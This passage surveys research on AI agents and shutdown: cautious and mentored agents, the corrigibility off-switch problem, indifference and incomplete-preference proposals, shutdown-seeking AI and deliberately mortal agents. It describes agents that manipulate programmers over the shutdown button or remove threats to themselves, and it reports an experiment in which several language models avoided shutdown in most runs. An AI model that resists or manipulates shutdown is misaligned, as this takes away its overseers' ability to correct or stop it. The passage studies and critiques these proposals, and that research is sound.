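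Cohen and colleagues take a similar approach with an agent called Mentee, which asks its mentor to explore for it when it expects to learn a lot. Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and it did better in a small simulation with a weak mentor. It is safe only if the mentor is careful, and even a careful mentor may fail to recognise a danger.

Another remedy is to make the agent cautious about anything it doesn't understand. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that lists its hypotheses from most to least probable, stops when their total probability passes a set level, and chooses the policy with the best worst case among them. Suppose the robot can take a short cut under a loose span or go round it, and has three hypotheses about the span:

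| Hypothesis | Probability | Value of the short cut | Value of going round |
|---|---|---|---|
| The span is firm | 90% | 1 | 0.5 |
| The span drops some grit | 8% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| The span falls | 2% | 0 | 0.5 |

The short cut is worth about 0.97 on average, so an ordinary robot takes it. A robot with its level set at 95% considers only the first two hypotheses and also takes the short cut. At 99% it must include the third, so it goes round.

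Because such an agent avoids experiments, Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor to show it better options. They prove that designers can make the agent cautious enough that it will probably never be the first to cause a given kind of event, even if they don't know how to define the event. The result covers the agent's own destruction, but no real computer could run the agent as they define it.

An agent that avoids everything without precedent will avoid a useful death as well as a pointless one. A robot with this kind of caution won't sacrifice itself to hold up the last span of a bridge, even if it values the bridge more than its own survival.

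### Preferences about the off switch

Engineers who want to switch the robot off face the same question of value. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) considers an agent that acts once, sees whether its programmers press a shutdown button, and then acts again. The agent pursues its normal goal if they don't press the button, and earns a fixed reward for shutting down if they do.

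Suppose the robot's normal work is worth 10 and there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the button. The robot can trick them to lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%, but either trick subtracts 1 from the value it gets.

| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
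| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

The robot tries to prevent a button press if the reward is too low and to cause one if it is too high, perhaps by behaving so alarmingly that the programmers press the button. Soares and colleagues suggest making the robot value being pressed and not being pressed equally, which here means a reward of 10. The idea goes back to *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010), which describes an AI that does not care whether someone blows it up.

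The main objection is that a robot indifferent to being shut down has no reason to maintain its shutdown button. If the button's wire comes loose and fixing it takes any effort, the robot will leave it loose. Soares and colleagues also want the agent to make sure that any machines it builds obey shutdown commands, and they say they know of no proposal that meets all their requirements.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed removing an agent's preference about whether it is shut down, instead of balancing it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out a theorem that Thornley proved in 2024. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers the outcome it expects if nobody presses the shutdown button will reliably try to prevent a press, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to cause one. Thornley's proposed agent has preferences only between histories of the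 same length. It prefers building two bridges in a year to building one, but has no preference between a one-year history and a five-year history.

Having no preference between two histories differs from being indifferent between them. An indifferent robot would prefer the five-year history if it had one extra screw. Someone who can't rank a career in law against a career in music usually still can't after a small rise in the lawyer's salary. A robot with gaps like this in its preferences has no reason to give anything up for a longer history, so it leaves the button alone. Epicurus similarly didn't think a longer life was better for being longer.

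Thorstad's main objection is that solutions like this make an agent perform much worse. This could happen if a girder were falling towards the robot. The girder would end the robot's history just as the button would, so a robot that won't give up anything to lengthen its history has no reason to step aside.

Thorstad also doubts that the problem is as general as many people think. He points out that his dog prefers to eat whatever it finds on a walk but drops it when he asks. An agent might similarly prefer to keep running but prefer to stop when asked. In an experiment he discusses, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling the models to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2% or less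 for the two OpenAI models, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Google DeepMind researchers later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. This suggests that the models were mostly trying to finish the problems, and gives little evidence that they valued survival for its own sake.

Other theorists would give termination a positive value. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down, and argue that such AIs can be kept from manipulating people into shutting them down. Martin and colleagues suggested using a death-seeking agent as a tripwire, since it would destroy itself once it became capable enough to be dangerous, but they warned that such an agent would also be a hazard. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) objects that an agent that shuts itself down immediately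 does no useful work.

### Building mortality in

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, argue that designers should make learning agents mortal. In most training, an agent that "dies" starts again in a new episode. Their agent would instead have sensors, limbs and a decision-making program that the environment can damage, and nobody would reset it after it reached a terminal state. Its main drive would be to keep itself going and preserve its future options.

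Empowerment is a measure of an agent's options, roughly how much its actions influence what happens next. An agent that can reliably bring about any of four outcomes has two bits of empowerment. A dead agent has none, so an agent that maximises empowerment avoids death without a special penalty for it.

Gradual damage is the most promising part of the proposal because it partly answers the problem of fatal mistakes. A robot whose joints wear out under heavy loads gets a warning before a load destroys it, much as pain warns people. It can also learn about irreversible actions from small losses. Christov-Moore and colleagues use the example of a glass jar, which is easy to open and close but very hard to put back together once broken. They expect agents with this kind of experience to be wary of drastic actions in general.

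They also expect mortal agents to care about others. A vulnerable agent has more options when the agents around it are healthy and reliable, so it has a reason to protect them. It may even come to treat them as extensions of itself. This argument makes sense where agents depend on one another, but it gives an agent no reason to protect anyone it could do without.

The cited experiments don't show that mortality produces care, because the researchers built the concern for others into the agents. In one, an agent gave up some of its own freedom of movement to give a pet more, but only after the researchers had included the pet's states among those the agent valued exploring. In another, two agents both had to keep their bodies in balance to survive. An agent helped its partner only when its own drive included the partner's needs, not when it could merely observe them.

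Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that wants to persist might resist shutdown. They reply that a powerful agent with no stake in the world might be more dangerous, and that vulnerable agents might accept correction because they share people's priorities. Ring and Orseau's results give a reason to doubt this, since their goal-seeking agent might eliminate threats to make itself safe, and it could see a person with a hand on the off switch as a threat. A robot that cared only about its own empowerment would also leave the bridge unfinished, because holding up the last span would leave it with no options.
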